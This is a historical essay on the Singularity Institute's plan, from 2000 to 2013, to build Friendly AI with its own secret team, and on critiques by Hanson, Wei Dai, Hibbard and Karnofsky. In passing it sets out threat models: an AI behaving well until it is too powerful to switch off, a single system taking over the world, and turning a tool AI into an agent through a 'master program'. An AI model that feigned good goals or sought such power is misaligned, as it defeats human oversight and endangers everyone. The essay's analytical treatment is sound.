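# The Singularity Institute's plan to build Friendly AI with its own team

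## What the institute meant to build, and why it thought it had to build it itself

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence was a small American research charity that studied how to make smarter-than-human AI safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, co-founded it in 2000, and it has been called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) since 2013. It focused on artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do at least the full range of intellectual work that humans do. Yudkowsky and his colleagues wanted the first superhuman AGI to be benevolent, and until about 2013 they hoped to build it with their own small team. They argued for this in papers, on the blog Overcoming Bias and, from 2009, on LessWrong, a community site about rationality that Yudkowsky founded.

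The plan combined three claims that need separate support: that somebody must develop Friendliness theory, that the institute should build the AI, and that it should do the work in private. Friendliness theory would show how to give an AI good goals and keep them stable as the AI changes itself.

### The aim from 2000 to 2011

Yudkowsky wanted to build an AI before he worried much about its goals. In *The Plan to Singularity* (1999), he proposed a "seed AI", a program that starts out less intelligent than a human and repeatedly redesigns itself, using its improved abilities each time, until it surpasses people. He set a target date of 2010 and preferred 2005. He was in a hurry because he expected nanotechnology to make possible a war that could destroy humanity, and he wanted a superhuman intelligence to arrive first and prevent it. The AI was to use its abilities to enhance itself until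 it could "decide what to do next".

At that stage Yudkowsky thought the job too big for any single project with realistic funding. Under his plan, volunteers would write the core of the system as open-source software, as they had written Linux, and companies would build an industry on it by using the AI to make programming cheaper. Soon after the institute's founding he added a note that withdrew most of this. The institute now planned to have a private research team design the seed AI instead of running an open-source effort. He reasoned that a better understanding of the problem might let a team succeed with fewer resources. He did not cite the danger from an AI with bad goals. He had therefore chosen an in-house team before he worked out the safety argument for it, which is some reason to examine closely how that argument gets from the danger to the need for such a team.

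Yudkowsky developed the safety argument in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), a near-book-length account of how to design a benevolent AI. The institute settled on defining a Friendly AI as a superhuman AI whose goals are, and stay, in harmony with what humans value. A superhuman AI without such goals is unfriendly, even if nobody meant harm. Yudkowsky ruled out designs that depend on limiting the AI's intelligence or feeding it false beliefs, because they would fail as it grew, and he thought it prudent to assume that nobody could restrain it by force. Safety therefore had to come from the AI's goals. He considered a sceptic's example in which someone asks an AI to solve the Riemann hypothesis and it turns the solar system into computing hardware, killing everyone. He answered that the audience, including the sceptic, knows this to be unfriendly, and that an AI that fully understood the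 judgement they were using might not need crude compromises in its design. This was hopeful, since an AI could understand that judgement and still not act on it.

In late 2002, Yudkowsky decided he was less ready to build an AI than he had thought. He recalled in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008) that he looked back at AI designs he had proposed in 1997 and saw that, so far as they were coherent enough to do anything, they would have ended in disaster. By 2001 he had noticed the problem of Friendliness, but he still planned to write code. He had also been judging his project against its rivals, and he now saw that even the best project available could kill everyone. He concluded that he should postpone building the AI, admit that he did not yet know how to do it, and work on the theory until he did.

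In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky divided the work of building Friendly AI into three problems: keeping a well-specified goal intact in a system that rewrites itself, choosing something good for the AI to do, and designing a framework for the goal that does not wipe out humanity by accident. He called the third the hard part. His proposal for the second was coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), in which the AI would pursue what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and had grown closer to the people we wish we were.

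Yudkowsky illustrated the idea with a man named Fred, who asks for box A because he wrongly believes it holds a diamond. The diamond is in box B, and a helper who knew this would go by Fred's wish for the diamond rather than his request for box A. CEV extends this to everyone and to much harder questions. The AI would act where people's extrapolated wishes agree, and would need more agreement to steer humanity towards a particular future than to keep it away from one. If the wishes proved too complicated to predict, it would call a programmer or shut itself down. He also described what the project had to do, which was to find the money and the people, solve the technical problems, teach the AI and start it running before anyone else launched a cruder self-improving system.

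The plan still followed the same sequence in 2011, when the mathematician John Baez interviewed Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky planned to write a book on rationality, spend at least a year studying mathematics, and then work on the decision theory of systems that modify themselves. After that, he would "finish the decision theory and implement it and run the AI". He openly said that much of the theory was missing. An AI that rewrites itself has to decide whether it can trust the reasoning of the version it is about to become, and the obvious way is to prove that whatever the new version proves is true. The obstacle is Löb's theorem. For a formal system at least as strong as ordinary arithmetic, write □P for "the system can prove P". The theorem states that if the system proves □P → P, it also proves P. A system that could show its own proofs to be reliable for every P would therefore prove every statement,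 including false ones. Yudkowsky told Baez that he did not know how a self-modifying AI could examine itself without concluding that it ought to delete its own prover. Eleven years after its founding, the institute still had an unsolved logic problem in the first of its three steps and was far from writing the program.

### The premises for Friendliness theory

The institute's argument has five premises. Most of the argument appears in its public case, *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010), and the rest comes from Yudkowsky's other writings.

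1. AGI is possible this century. Yudkowsky pointed out to Baez that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, and that physics allows a mind at least a million times faster than a human one. This shows that such a mind could exist and gives no date for it. Yudkowsky and colleagues admitted that they could not be confident of human-level AI within a few decades, and asked only that people making plans not rule it out.

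2. An intelligence explosion could give the first such system decisive power. The mathematician I. J. Good proposed in 1965 that machines able to improve themselves would keep finding further improvements and leave human intelligence far behind. The speed depends on whether each gain makes the next one easier faster than the easy gains run out. The institute conceded that this was hard to estimate, but leaned towards a sudden rise because it expected software to be the bottleneck. By the time somebody wrote the right program, there might be plenty of spare hardware on which to run many fast copies. The idea still has defenders: William MacAskill and a co-author argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI able to speed up research could bring a century of technological progress in a few years. That is a claim about pace, though, and one could accept it without expecting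 a single system to end up on top.

3. Most possible goals are bad for humans. The institute expected indifference and not malice. An AI pursuing almost any goal would have uses for the energy and materials that people need to live. It might also act benevolently until it was powerful, since humans would otherwise switch it off, so good behaviour early on would be weak evidence of good goals.

4. Partial success in specifying human values may be worth little. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, programmers train an AI to make humans smile and it covers the solar system with tiny smiley faces. Copying down the values people hold today would not be enough either, because an AI with the explicit values of 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery. These examples establish that some near misses are total losses. They do not establish how common such near misses are.

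5. Developers must design safety in from the start. An AI improving itself might make a million changes to its code in a row, and none of them can be allowed to spoil its goals. Yudkowsky's model here was Gandhi, who does not want to kill and so refuses a pill that would make him want to. An AI that could foresee the effects of its own changes would likewise protect the goals it began with, which helps only if they were right at the beginning. In a chapter for a 2008 volume on global catastrophic risks, Yudkowsky added that Friendliness is not a module that engineers can bolt on to a polished design at the last minute. He gave neural networks as an example of a method whose inventors had not been thinking about the problem and whose workings were hard to make transparent afterwards.

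If all five premises are true, somebody needs to work out Friendliness theory before anybody builds AGI. The premises leave open who should build the AGI. A university, a company or a government could do so with a theory the institute had published. The 2010 paper comes to roughly this conclusion. Yudkowsky and his colleagues wrote that the institute was too small to do all the necessary research and wanted to "seed" it elsewhere, among computer scientists working on stable goals, neuroscientists working on brain emulation, and scholars of risk and of international cooperation. The paper doesn't mention the institute building an AI, although a year later Yudkowsky told Baez that he hoped to do this. The paper may have been cautious because it was written for outsiders, or the hope may have been more Yudkowsky's than his co-authors'.

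### The further premises for building it themselves

To get from the theory to an in-house project, the institute needed at least two more premises.

6. Other developers will not take the problem seriously in time. Yudkowsky's evidence came mostly from his own dealings with AGI researchers. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* he wrote that a researcher who admits to not being ready to write code loses standing at once, and that the fear of a rival finishing first seemed much more real to these people than the fear of making a fatal mistake themselves. In the 2008 chapter Yudkowsky observed that even open discussion of human-level AI took some daring in the field, and that precautions against superhuman AI lay two levels beyond that. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's director, was still giving a version of this reason in 2013, when he explained in Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI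 strategy* (2013) that the institute had to start making technical progress "since no one else will".

7. A theory handed to a finished project will not fit its design. In a debate that Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) republished as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky described several ways in which AGI might come about and could see only one that was precise enough to produce a Friendly AI. Programmers with a deep understanding of intelligence would have to build, along a planned path, a mind that makes only those changes to itself that it can prove correct, or at least not catastrophic. A team that had reached AGI by trial and error could not add this property later and would have to begin again.

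The premise about design implies only that people who understand Friendliness must work on the design from its first day. They could do that inside somebody else's project if its leaders accepted them, so the argument for a separate project depends mostly on the prediction that no leaders would. The institute was also trying to make that prediction false, and every AI researcher it persuaded through its papers and blog posts weakened that argument. Robin Hanson, the economist on the other side of the debate, similarly wrote that much of the urgency in Yudkowsky's case came from most AI researchers disagreeing with it, and that if they agreed, governments would probably regulate AI as severely as nuclear weapons.

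The institute's eighth assumption, which it seldom defended at length, was that a careful team could finish first. Shane Legg, an AI researcher who later co-founded DeepMind, questioned it in a comment on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. Legg thought that anyone who tried to solve Friendliness without a concrete AGI design would miss important things. He also expected the solution to take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so a team that did the theory first would probably lose the race. Another commenter replied that there is no point in reaching a bad outcome sooner. That is true, but it does not answer Legg, because a careful team that finishes second changes nothing unless the winner uses its theory. A third reader suggested that if Yudkowsky finished the theory while someone else finished the AGI, the two might be combined to some extent. But if the theory could be transferred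 that way, the institute had less need to build an AGI itself. To justify the plan, it had to believe both that its theory would not transfer and that it had a real chance of finishing first.

None of these premises settles whether the team should keep its work secret.

### Hanson's objection

Hanson, who taught at George Mason University, attacked the idea of a winning team when he and Yudkowsky argued on Overcoming Bias in late 2008. He began with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose staff use their tools to make better tools and keep the gains to themselves until they can take over the world economy. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, whose team publicly demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart had seen early that computers could help people improve computers. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team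 dispersed without having become remarkably productive even at making tools. Hanson thought this was because good tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users, as well as a few big ones. Yudkowsky thought the case was too different from AI, because Engelbart's tools did not add enough to the abilities of the people improving them.

They disagreed most about what Hanson called locality, or whether improvements stay inside the project that makes them. He distinguished a system's architecture, its few most basic design features, from its content, the many small modular pieces it accumulates. If AI improves mainly by gaining content, and developers share standards that let them share content, the AI industry as a whole might grow very fast, but it is hard to see how one project could pull far ahead of the rest. For that to happen, architecture would have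 to matter enormously. Hanson imagined twenty deep insights, each of which doubles a system's effectiveness. Together they would multiply it by 2²⁰, or about a million, which he thought nowhere near enough. By his rough measure, a system able to take over the world would need about ten orders of magnitude more capacity than one human, which takes some 33 doublings even if it starts at the human level. He had seen no sign of such a run of insights in AI research, only "innumerable permutations on a few recycled architectural concepts".

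Yudkowsky replied that AI programs cannot easily share what they learn. Even if two AIs run the same source code, each forms its own concept of an apple when it first sees one, so neither can easily use the other's later thoughts about apples. Sharing is harder still between AIs with different architectures. Improvements to source code are also hard to share, because a change that works in one design may make no sense in another. AIs able to understand and adapt one another's improvements would already be able to do AI research, and by then, he argued, the intelligence explosion should have begun. His evidence was the state of the field in 2008, when someone writing a new program could obtain raw data but no ready-made knowledge, and the systems presented at AGI conferences had almost nothing in common. Hanson answered that visionaries always take incompatible approaches, and that designs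 converge once people build working products for customers. The field Yudkowsky described had not reached that stage, so its state in 2008 could not show that designs would remain incompatible.

Yudkowsky also argued that even if AIs shared their improvements freely, they could not share them with human brains, and people would become like a country "that no one can invest in". He thought an economy of fast AIs without humane values would gain by cutting humans out. Hanson expected the AIs to leave people alone, because an attack on humans would threaten the property rights and other institutions that kept peace among the AIs themselves. Even if Yudkowsky was right, this argument supports only part of the institute's case. It gives a reason to want Friendliness theory in a world of many competing AIs, perhaps a stronger one, since every developer would need it, but no reason for a small team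 to build one Friendly AI, which would be one participant among many, so the plan to build depended on locality far more than the need for theory did.

Hanson also had a political objection. A project that announced a plan to take over the world with an AI would look like an act of war to anyone who thought it might succeed, even if its intended values were kind. Yudkowsky pointed to CEV, under which the programmers would not impose their own values on anybody. Hanson accepted that CEV might be a superior scheme but replied that many people would still object to being placed under it. He also doubted that the project could stay hidden. Yudkowsky had allowed that the AI's rise might take two years, and Hanson noted that if it became visible after one, the world would have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping security for two years "may be difficult but is hardly unheard-of".

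By the end, Hanson said he approved of someone working on such plans and objected only to how much attention such an unlikely scenario might draw. But he could not explain Yudkowsky's confidence. He asked why Yudkowsky could not tell people what his insights into AI were, if he had any that the rest of the field lacked.

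## The team it wanted, and the doubts of sympathetic readers

The institute meant to share its AI designs only with people it had chosen carefully, which partly answered Hanson's question. Luke Muehlhauser described these people in a June 2012 LessWrong post, *Building toward a Friendly AI team*. He called building towards such a team a key part of the institute's strategy, though he did not think it obvious that the institute should eventually host one.

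### Recruiting

Muehlhauser listed six main qualities that he wanted in members of the team:

- Mathematical ability, probably at the level of a medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The team would have to create a lot of new mathematics.
- Trustworthiness, because the team would work on AI designs that could be dangerous in the hands of people who cared less about safety.
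- Altruism, because the fate of humanity might depend on them.
- Determination, because the problem was very hard.
- Commitment to reducing the risk from AI, so that Google or a hedge fund could not hire them away along with what they knew.
- Unusual rationality, to avoid philosophical confusion and help the group work well together.

He admitted that the number of people on Earth who qualified "may be very close to 0", especially because so few were committed to reducing AI risk. The institute would therefore have to create some. Muehlhauser thought mathematical ability was harder to change than the other qualities, so the institute would first find people who had it. It would teach them about AI risk and rationality, and concentrate on the few who became deeply committed to both. It would then pick the most altruistic, trustworthy and determined of those, try them out for three months,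 and keep the best few for the team.

A year earlier, the Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) already included visits to the Mathematical Olympiad and similar events to look for researchers. If donations rose by $500,000 and stayed there, the institute would hire two more full-time researchers and run a two-week summer programme for young people with strong contest results. The plan's stated aim was to solve open problems in Friendly AI theory, with research for the public among its top priorities, and it did not mention a team that would build an AI. The institute's 2010 paper had also made a public case for the theory and left out the plan to build.

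Several readers of Muehlhauser's post doubted that contests were the right place to look for recruits. One pointed out that recruits still at school would need another five to ten years of study before they could do basic research. Someone replied that they could spend those years getting interested in rationality and AI risk. That is reasonable for a research institute, but less so for a team that has to finish before anyone else. A young mathematician suggested taking mathematicians closer to average ability who met the other criteria, since a new theory needs only a few people with creative ideas but many who can develop them.

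Muehlhauser also argued that preparing for a team was worthwhile even if the institute never hosted one, because the preparation would leave it with a better organisation and more capable people working on AI risk. This is plausible for much of what he proposed, which included better bookkeeping and fundraising. One reader objected that the preparation could do harm, because AGI researchers could more easily dismiss the institute's warnings as self-serving if it was competing with them. Persuading those researchers was the institute's main alternative to building the AI itself.

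### The money

In February 2011, Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell interviewed Jasen Murray and others at the institute. They said it spent about $500,000 a year and had taken in $500,000 to $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from the investor Peter Thiel. They were still laying the groundwork for a project to build a Friendly AI. Once that was done and they had the right team, they said, the project "could cost several million dollars per year", several times the institute's budget.

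By the end of 2012 the institute had sold its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, to Singularity University, a separate organisation. According to the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), most of the proceeds would go into a separate fund for a "Friendly AI team" rather than daily operations.

The institute also tried out a small team that November. Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff, Paul Christiano and Mihály Barasz spent a week at its office in Berkeley working on one mathematical problem. The institute mainly wanted to test its ideas about the best team size and find out whether the problem was tractable. The four participants estimated that their result was worth one to three papers. That was encouraging for the theory, but a week of mathematics could not test whether the team could also design and build an AI, as it would have to.

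### The case for secrecy

The institute argued for secrecy because it expected most of its work to be useful for building an unfriendly AI as well as a Friendly one. In 2011, a LessWrong reader asking about the institute's apparent lack of rigour quoted Yudkowsky as saying at that year's Summit that most of what one needs to know to build Friendly AI is a "rigorous understanding of AGI rather than Friendly parts per se". Muehlhauser likewise expected most of the team's work to be on AI architectures and only a smaller part on Friendliness theory. A careless developer could ignore the work on goals and use the rest to build an unfriendly AI sooner. The staff Karnofsky interviewed gave much the same reason for their doubts about seeking patents or selling products.

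Another reason was that Yudkowsky wanted careful projects to build a long-term lead over careless ones. They could not do this if they published everything that was not yet dangerous, so he was prepared to hold back results that were harmless in themselves.

Both reasons depend on the institute knowing, or coming to know, something about AI that other researchers did not. The reader who quoted Yudkowsky's talk saw little sign of this. The reader argued that if Friendly AI was mostly a matter of understanding AGI, AI researchers should be able to recognise good work by the institute, but hardly any academics thought it was doing any. Muehlhauser sympathised with this sort of complaint. In a comment on *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*, he agreed that the institute would seem to lack rigour until it published more, and said he talked about this "almost non-stop" to his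 colleagues.

In practice the institute published a good deal. By December 2012 it counted more than 30 papers and dozens of original articles on LessWrong, including work on decision theory, the part of the problem closest to its hopes for a self-modifying AI. Muehlhauser described secrecy as something to decide case by case, and the result of the November workshop was still unpublished when the newsletter came out. Much of Yudkowsky's and his colleague Carl Shulman's thinking about strategy was also unavailable to outsiders, but Muehlhauser told a critic in 2013 that this was largely because they had not written it down, despite his many attempts to get them to. The secrecy policy was mainly about work the institute hoped to do later. One reader of the recruiting post concluded that the institute must be keeping its source code secret, but there was probably little to hide, since Muehlhauser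 was still saying in 2013 that a team was years away.

Some readers thought it was a bad policy even for that. One imagined a donor backing away after learning that the institute was training teenagers to build an AI and could not discuss their progress. Another argued that, by its own standards, the institute should not be trying to build a Friendly AI if safety depended on perfect secrecy and loyalty from even half a dozen researchers. The second objection is hard to answer because the institute rejected AI designs that were safe only as long as nothing went wrong, yet proposed to run its project that way.

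### Whether the team could stop

Wei Dai, a LessWrong contributor who had invented a decision theory that the institute admired, shared most of its assumptions and became its most persistent critic. He had argued that an attempt to build Friendly AI on Yudkowsky's ideas would probably increase the danger. People at the institute usually answered that it was too early to tell, and that a team should first investigate whether the approach was feasible and safe. In *How can we ensure that a Friendly AI team will be sane enough?* (2012), Wei Dai replied that even the investigation would be risky unless the investigators were very rational. They might overrate their abilities and so judge a dangerous design to be safe. They might also be unwilling to stop if it meant wasting years of work on the theory or giving up their status and identity as Friendly AI researchers. Even if most of them decided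 to stop, a member who disagreed could leave and use what the team had learned to start an AGI project.

Muehlhauser's criteria may have made this worse. In a comment on *Building toward a Friendly AI team*, Wei Dai wrote that a highly rational person would probably see AI risk as the best thing to work on, but would be quite uncertain about it and ready to change their mind. A recruiter looking for deep commitment might turn that person away. Wei Dai wanted people who strongly suspected that every idea had a flaw. Muehlhauser thanked him and said he was writing a follow-up that would incorporate his points.

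Shulman had already given the institute's main reply. He wrote that one purpose of a small team was to create a group that could abandon any line of research it could not show to be safe. Yudkowsky called this "halt, melt, and catch fire". Shulman accepted that it was a target, not a guarantee, which leaves open how the institute would reach it.

Readers suggested ways to check the team's work. One recommended copying a NASA software group in which the testers and programmers were almost adversaries. Another proposed that one group try to prove a design feasible while a second tried to disprove it. A third suggested a method from publishing, in which two proofreaders check the same book and the overlap between their lists is used to estimate roughly how many errors remain. If proofreader A finds x errors that B misses, B finds y that A misses, and both find c, then about xy/c errors are left.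 With x = 4, y = 2 and c = 8, the estimate is one.

The estimate works only if the proofreaders make their mistakes independently, and another reader pointed to evidence that programmers' mistakes are correlated even when they work separately. The problem would probably be worse for people the institute had trained in the same ideas about rationality and AI. If they had all learned the same mistake, their agreement would not be evidence that they were right.

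In 2013 Muehlhauser called several of the suggestions reasonable and hoped the matter would become clearer over time. Wei Dai objected that the schemes would at least double the resources the project needed and slow it down compared with developers who did not care about Friendliness. Muehlhauser replied that he had always expected Friendly AI to be extremely hard and to need enormous resources. Wei Dai then asked how MIRI, if it changed its mind, would stop all the people its public work had drawn into the subject. Muehlhauser passed on Yudkowsky's suggestion that the three of them talk in person. Secrecy would have avoided this problem, but it would also have excluded the outsiders best placed to tell the team to stop.

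### The record of philosophy

In another comment in June 2012, Wei Dai asked who would catch Yudkowsky's mistakes, since the institute seemed to want him as the one philosopher on a team of mathematicians. He thought that if the institute did not expect to find a second person with sufficient skill, that was reason enough not to build a Friendly AI. Muehlhauser later said that he too wanted others on the team with at least Yudkowsky's philosophical ability. He thought they would be harder to find than one-in-ten-million mathematicians, though not impossible, and he admitted that nobody knew how to teach the skill he had in mind.

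Wei Dai made a broader argument in *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame* (2013). An "outside view" of a project is a forecast based on how similar projects have turned out, ignoring what seems special about this one. Philosophers have made progress on many questions, but they agree on the answers to almost no important ones. The designers of a Friendly AI would have to take a position on many such questions, openly or without noticing, and the AI might then make those positions permanent. If, for illustration, a design depended on ten independent philosophical answers and the team had a 90 per cent chance of getting each one right, its chance of getting all ten right would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. Wei Dai did not see how a team could reach the "very high standards of proof" that Shulman had promised.

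One reader replied that philosophy's record looks worse than it is, because people stop calling a problem philosophical once somebody solves it. Wei Dai thought that most of the problems that had left philosophy this way had answers people could check by proof or experiment, and that the problems in designing a Friendly AI did not look like that.

Yudkowsky replied that he expected the true answers to hard philosophical questions to fit on a page or less once people had cleared up their confusions. He did not think other philosophers' failures were much evidence about his own chances, because they approached the problems in ways he would never consider. He made an exception for Gary Drescher, who he said had solved the problem of free will the same way he had. Wei Dai responded that a short answer can still be hard to find, as with whether P equals NP, an open problem in computer science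 whose answer is a single yes or no. He was afraid that Yudkowsky would get the answers wrong and think they were right, not that he would fail and waste his donors' money. Wei Dai believed very able people had made this mistake before, including those who developed Bayesian decision theory and Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction. Both had looked excellent until people found problems that the inventors had missed.

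Yudkowsky may have been right that his methods were better than most philosophers'. But his confidence in his own answers could not prove this, since Wei Dai was worried about people who are confident but mistaken.

Christiano, who disagreed with Yudkowsky on many of these points, questioned whether the team had to solve the problems at all. It could try to build an AI that pursues what people would have wanted if they had thought for longer, or one that leaves them in control and able to make further choices. People would then have time to do the philosophy. Wei Dai thought that defining "thought longer" or "remain in control" was itself one of the hard problems. Christiano replied that people do not always need a formal definition of something to achieve it. If Christiano was right, the outlook was better than Wei Dai feared, but the institute also had less need for the complete theory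 it wanted to finish before building anything.

### Finishing before anyone else

In January 2013, Joshua Fox and Kaj Sotala asked how a team that perfected its theory first could finish before less careful rivals. Legg had raised a similar problem in 2008, but Sotala was much closer to the institute, having co-written research for it. Wei Dai's arguments made the problem harder, because each extra check on the team's judgement would delay the team but not its rivals.

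Yudkowsky's hope of building a lead through secrecy was one possible answer. A team that reads everything its rivals publish, and publishes nothing, has an advantage over them. But that advantage is limited to the team's own discoveries, and a few mathematicians would have to discover a great deal to stay ahead of a whole field whose members were learning from one another.

In his 2013 exchange under *How can we ensure that a Friendly AI team will be sane enough?*, Muehlhauser wrote that the chance of a non-profit building Friendly AI before the rest of the world built AGI looked "pretty slim" to him. He doubted that MIRI's value came from that chance. He expected work on the theory to show which parts of the problem were hard and which parts other people could do, and he argued that an AI with "120 points" of safety effort behind it would be better than one with 40. Wei Dai was unsure even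 of that, because an AI with almost the right values might do something worse than an indifferent one, such as keeping people alive in misery. Muehlhauser agreed that this was possible and needed more study. His argument is a good defence of research on Friendliness, but by then MIRI's own director no longer relied on the assumption that a careful team could win.

### Politics and consent

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, had objected to the plan on different grounds ten years earlier. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), he argued that the institute had left out politics. The most powerful AIs would belong to corporations and governments, which would give them values that served profit or political and military power. Hibbard thought only a strong public movement could force these organisations to protect everyone's interests, through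 regulation and an agency to monitor AI development. He also noted that the institute's guidelines left words such as "valid" and "good" for programmers to define, so a wealthy organisation could define them to suit itself.

Hibbard was attacking a passage in *Creating Friendly AI* in which Yudkowsky predicted that any regulations Congress adopted would be unworkable. Yudkowsky had written there that the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who were the most likely to handle Friendliness well. By 2008 he no longer trusted other researchers to do so, and he cited their carelessness as a reason for the institute to build the AI itself. He had therefore given up one of his arguments against regulation.

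Yudkowsky's reply (2003), *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, came the next day. He thought the danger was that people would destroy the world by accident, and that few would do it on purpose. He argued that anyone who understood AI well enough to give it a chosen set of values could also give it values that fairly represented humanity, so there was "nothing to fight over". People who wanted an AI to serve only themselves would lack the understanding to make it obey them. He also thought regulation would not help, because he could not write guidelines that would make a project safe unless its researchers already understood the subject well enough to write them themselves.

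This is a serious argument about accidents, but it does not address consent. A team that could choose fair values might not do so, and Yudkowsky's main assurance was that he found it hard to believe anyone capable of the work would use it for something "so small and mean". People might also reasonably want a say in what counts as fair.

Later that month Yudkowsky challenged Hibbard to name one specific, enforceable regulation that would improve the chances of a good outcome. Hibbard replied that he did not have all the answers about how to regulate, and that his case rested on the high probability of unsafe AI without regulation. He later drafted a regulation at the institute's request. He came to think that the institute's members had contempt for democracy and for ordinary people, and compared them to Marxists he had argued with in the 1960s and 1970s.

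CEV did not satisfy Hibbard either. In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005), he welcomed the removal of the undefined terms but complained that Yudkowsky was still discounting politics before the AI's arrival. CEV would extrapolate what people want without asking whether they agree to the project. In an email of May 2006, *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Hibbard asked whether the institute intended to build an AI that would take over the world before governments had time to react and, if not, how anyone could enforce its design without government action. The institute later gave Hibbard a $1,000 prize, in 2012, for a paper on avoiding unintended AI behaviour, and it made him a research associate. He and the institute had more in common on designing safe AI than on politics.

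## Holden Karnofsky's 2012 review and the institute's replies

Wei Dai and other sympathetic readers mostly asked who should be on the team and whether the team could stop, but in May 2012 Holden Karnofsky asked whether donors should fund the institute at all. Karnofsky was co-executive director of GiveWell, which he and Elie Hassenfeld had started in 2007 to find charities with proven results, mainly in international aid. People kept asking GiveWell about the institute, which was outside GiveWell's scope until 2011, when it launched GiveWell Labs to consider any kind of cause. Karnofsky posted his review, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, only on LessWrong because he expected everyone interested to see it there.

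GiveWell decided not to recommend the institute. Speaking for himself, Karnofsky added that withholding money would probably do more for the institute's mission than donating, although he thought it should have some funding. He considered preventing human extinction a promising cause and suggested that donors who cared about it set money aside for future grants. Muehlhauser read a draft and agreed that the complaints were either correct or had not been clearly answered in the institute's writing. The institute then published two official replies, one by Yudkowsky within six weeks and a longer one by Muehlhauser in July.

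### A design that nobody could test

Karnofsky asked readers to imagine that the institute had built an AI far more intelligent than people and had a formal argument that the AI's goals were Friendly. In this scenario, a hundred of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the argument before the institute switched the AI on. He thought there was a more than 90 per cent chance that the outcome would be about as bad as one caused by an unfriendly AI.

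Karnofsky admitted that he had no tight argument for this figure. He quoted Wei Dai's comparison with cryptography, where, despite decades of practice, researchers still prove schemes secure and later find that the proof was wrong or used a poor definition of security. Karnofsky added that the team might correctly formalise values that turn out to be catastrophic, or give the AI a faulty way of learning about the world, a fault that might not show until the AI had greatly changed its surroundings. By the institute's own arguments, a small error in any of these could be fatal. Karnofsky thought that complex plans usually fail when people cannot test and adjust them, and this plan left no room for experiments.

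Muehlhauser (2012), in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*, agreed that the problem was this hard and gave more reasons. The AI's values might change when it revised its basic picture of what the world contains. Perhaps nobody was altruistic enough to build a Friendly AI instead of one that would make them ruler of the universe. The idea might even be incoherent. Human brains prove that general intelligence is possible, but there is no such proof yet that an agent can stably pursue a fixed set of preferences about the world. He still thought not trying was worse, "because then you almost certainly get uFAI" (unfriendly AI).

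Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, challenged Karnofsky's number. He had never thought that a proof would guarantee safety, and he expected safety to depend mostly on choosing the right thing to prove. He argued that human wishes have finite complexity, since the brain has hundreds or thousands of distinct areas, not trillions. He asked how Karnofsky could know in advance that all those experts would miss something. The question is fair because Karnofsky based his figure on intuition. But the finite complexity of human wishes means only that there is an answer to find. Yudkowsky wrote that he would be fairly relaxed if humanity had two hundred years and no penalty for guessing wrong, but the institute expected neither condition to hold.

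Even if Karnofsky's figure was right, whether to build the AI also depended on the alternatives. Suppose, for illustration, that the team's AI has a 10 per cent chance of going well. The team should go ahead if the only alternative is a careless rival whose AI has a 2 per cent chance, but it should wait if waiting would let people find a method with a 30 per cent chance. In practice the team would not know which of these would happen, so let p be the probability that the careless rival finishes first while the team waits. Waiting then has a 0.02p + 0.30(1 − p) chance of a good outcome, which equals 10 per cent when p is about 0.71. On these numbers, the team should build its AI only if it thinks the rival is more than about 71 per cent likely to finish first. Muehlhauser believed that the alternatives were close to hopeless, whereas Karnofsky believed that there was a much better one.

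### Tools and agents

Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), in *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*, had already argued about this alternative by telephone and email. Jaan Tallinn, one of Skype's founding engineers, supported the institute. Karnofsky's idea depends on a distinction between two kinds of program:

- A tool calculates which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a fixed set of data D. It then shows the user A, the outcomes A would probably lead to, and other actions that scored well.
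- An agent makes the same calculation and then carries out A.

Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps. It scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one, and a driver who dislikes that route can ask for another. It has no reason to trick the driver. Karnofsky believed that nearly all software either worked this way or easily could, and he expected the same of AGI. If programmers can separate calculating the best action from carrying it out, they can leave out the second step. A tool in this sense differed from the "oracle" that the institute had discussed, which was usually an AI with its own goals that people confine and question.

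Karnofsky thought a tool AGI could be so helpful that it would make all earlier Friendliness theory moot. Researchers could use it to work on the theory, inspect its reasoning, and test a set of goals before giving them to an agent. He was therefore open to eventually building agents, but he wanted people to get there by experiment.

He also answered arguments he had heard from the institute's supporters. One was that AGI would come from self-improvement, and he replied that a tool could improve itself for a set number of rounds and then stop. Another was that AGI would need to gather data. He replied that a tool could suggest what to collect, and that people could stop reviewing particular steps once those steps had proved reliable. Somebody might still launch an agent to gain power, but Karnofsky thought anyone that reckless would not slow down to use Friendliness theory either, so the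 remedy was security measures to prevent the launch.

Tallinn doubted that tool AIs would remain tools. Once a system can predict which action best serves a goal, anyone can add a short "master" program that repeatedly queries it for the next action and carries that action out. In one of his examples, the master program queries the system for what data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. He also expected competing groups to cut the time their systems spent waiting for people. Karnofsky agreed that adding such a program would probably be easy. He was more worried about an owner using the tool to take over the world, and he did not expect developers to release a system they knew was unsafe.

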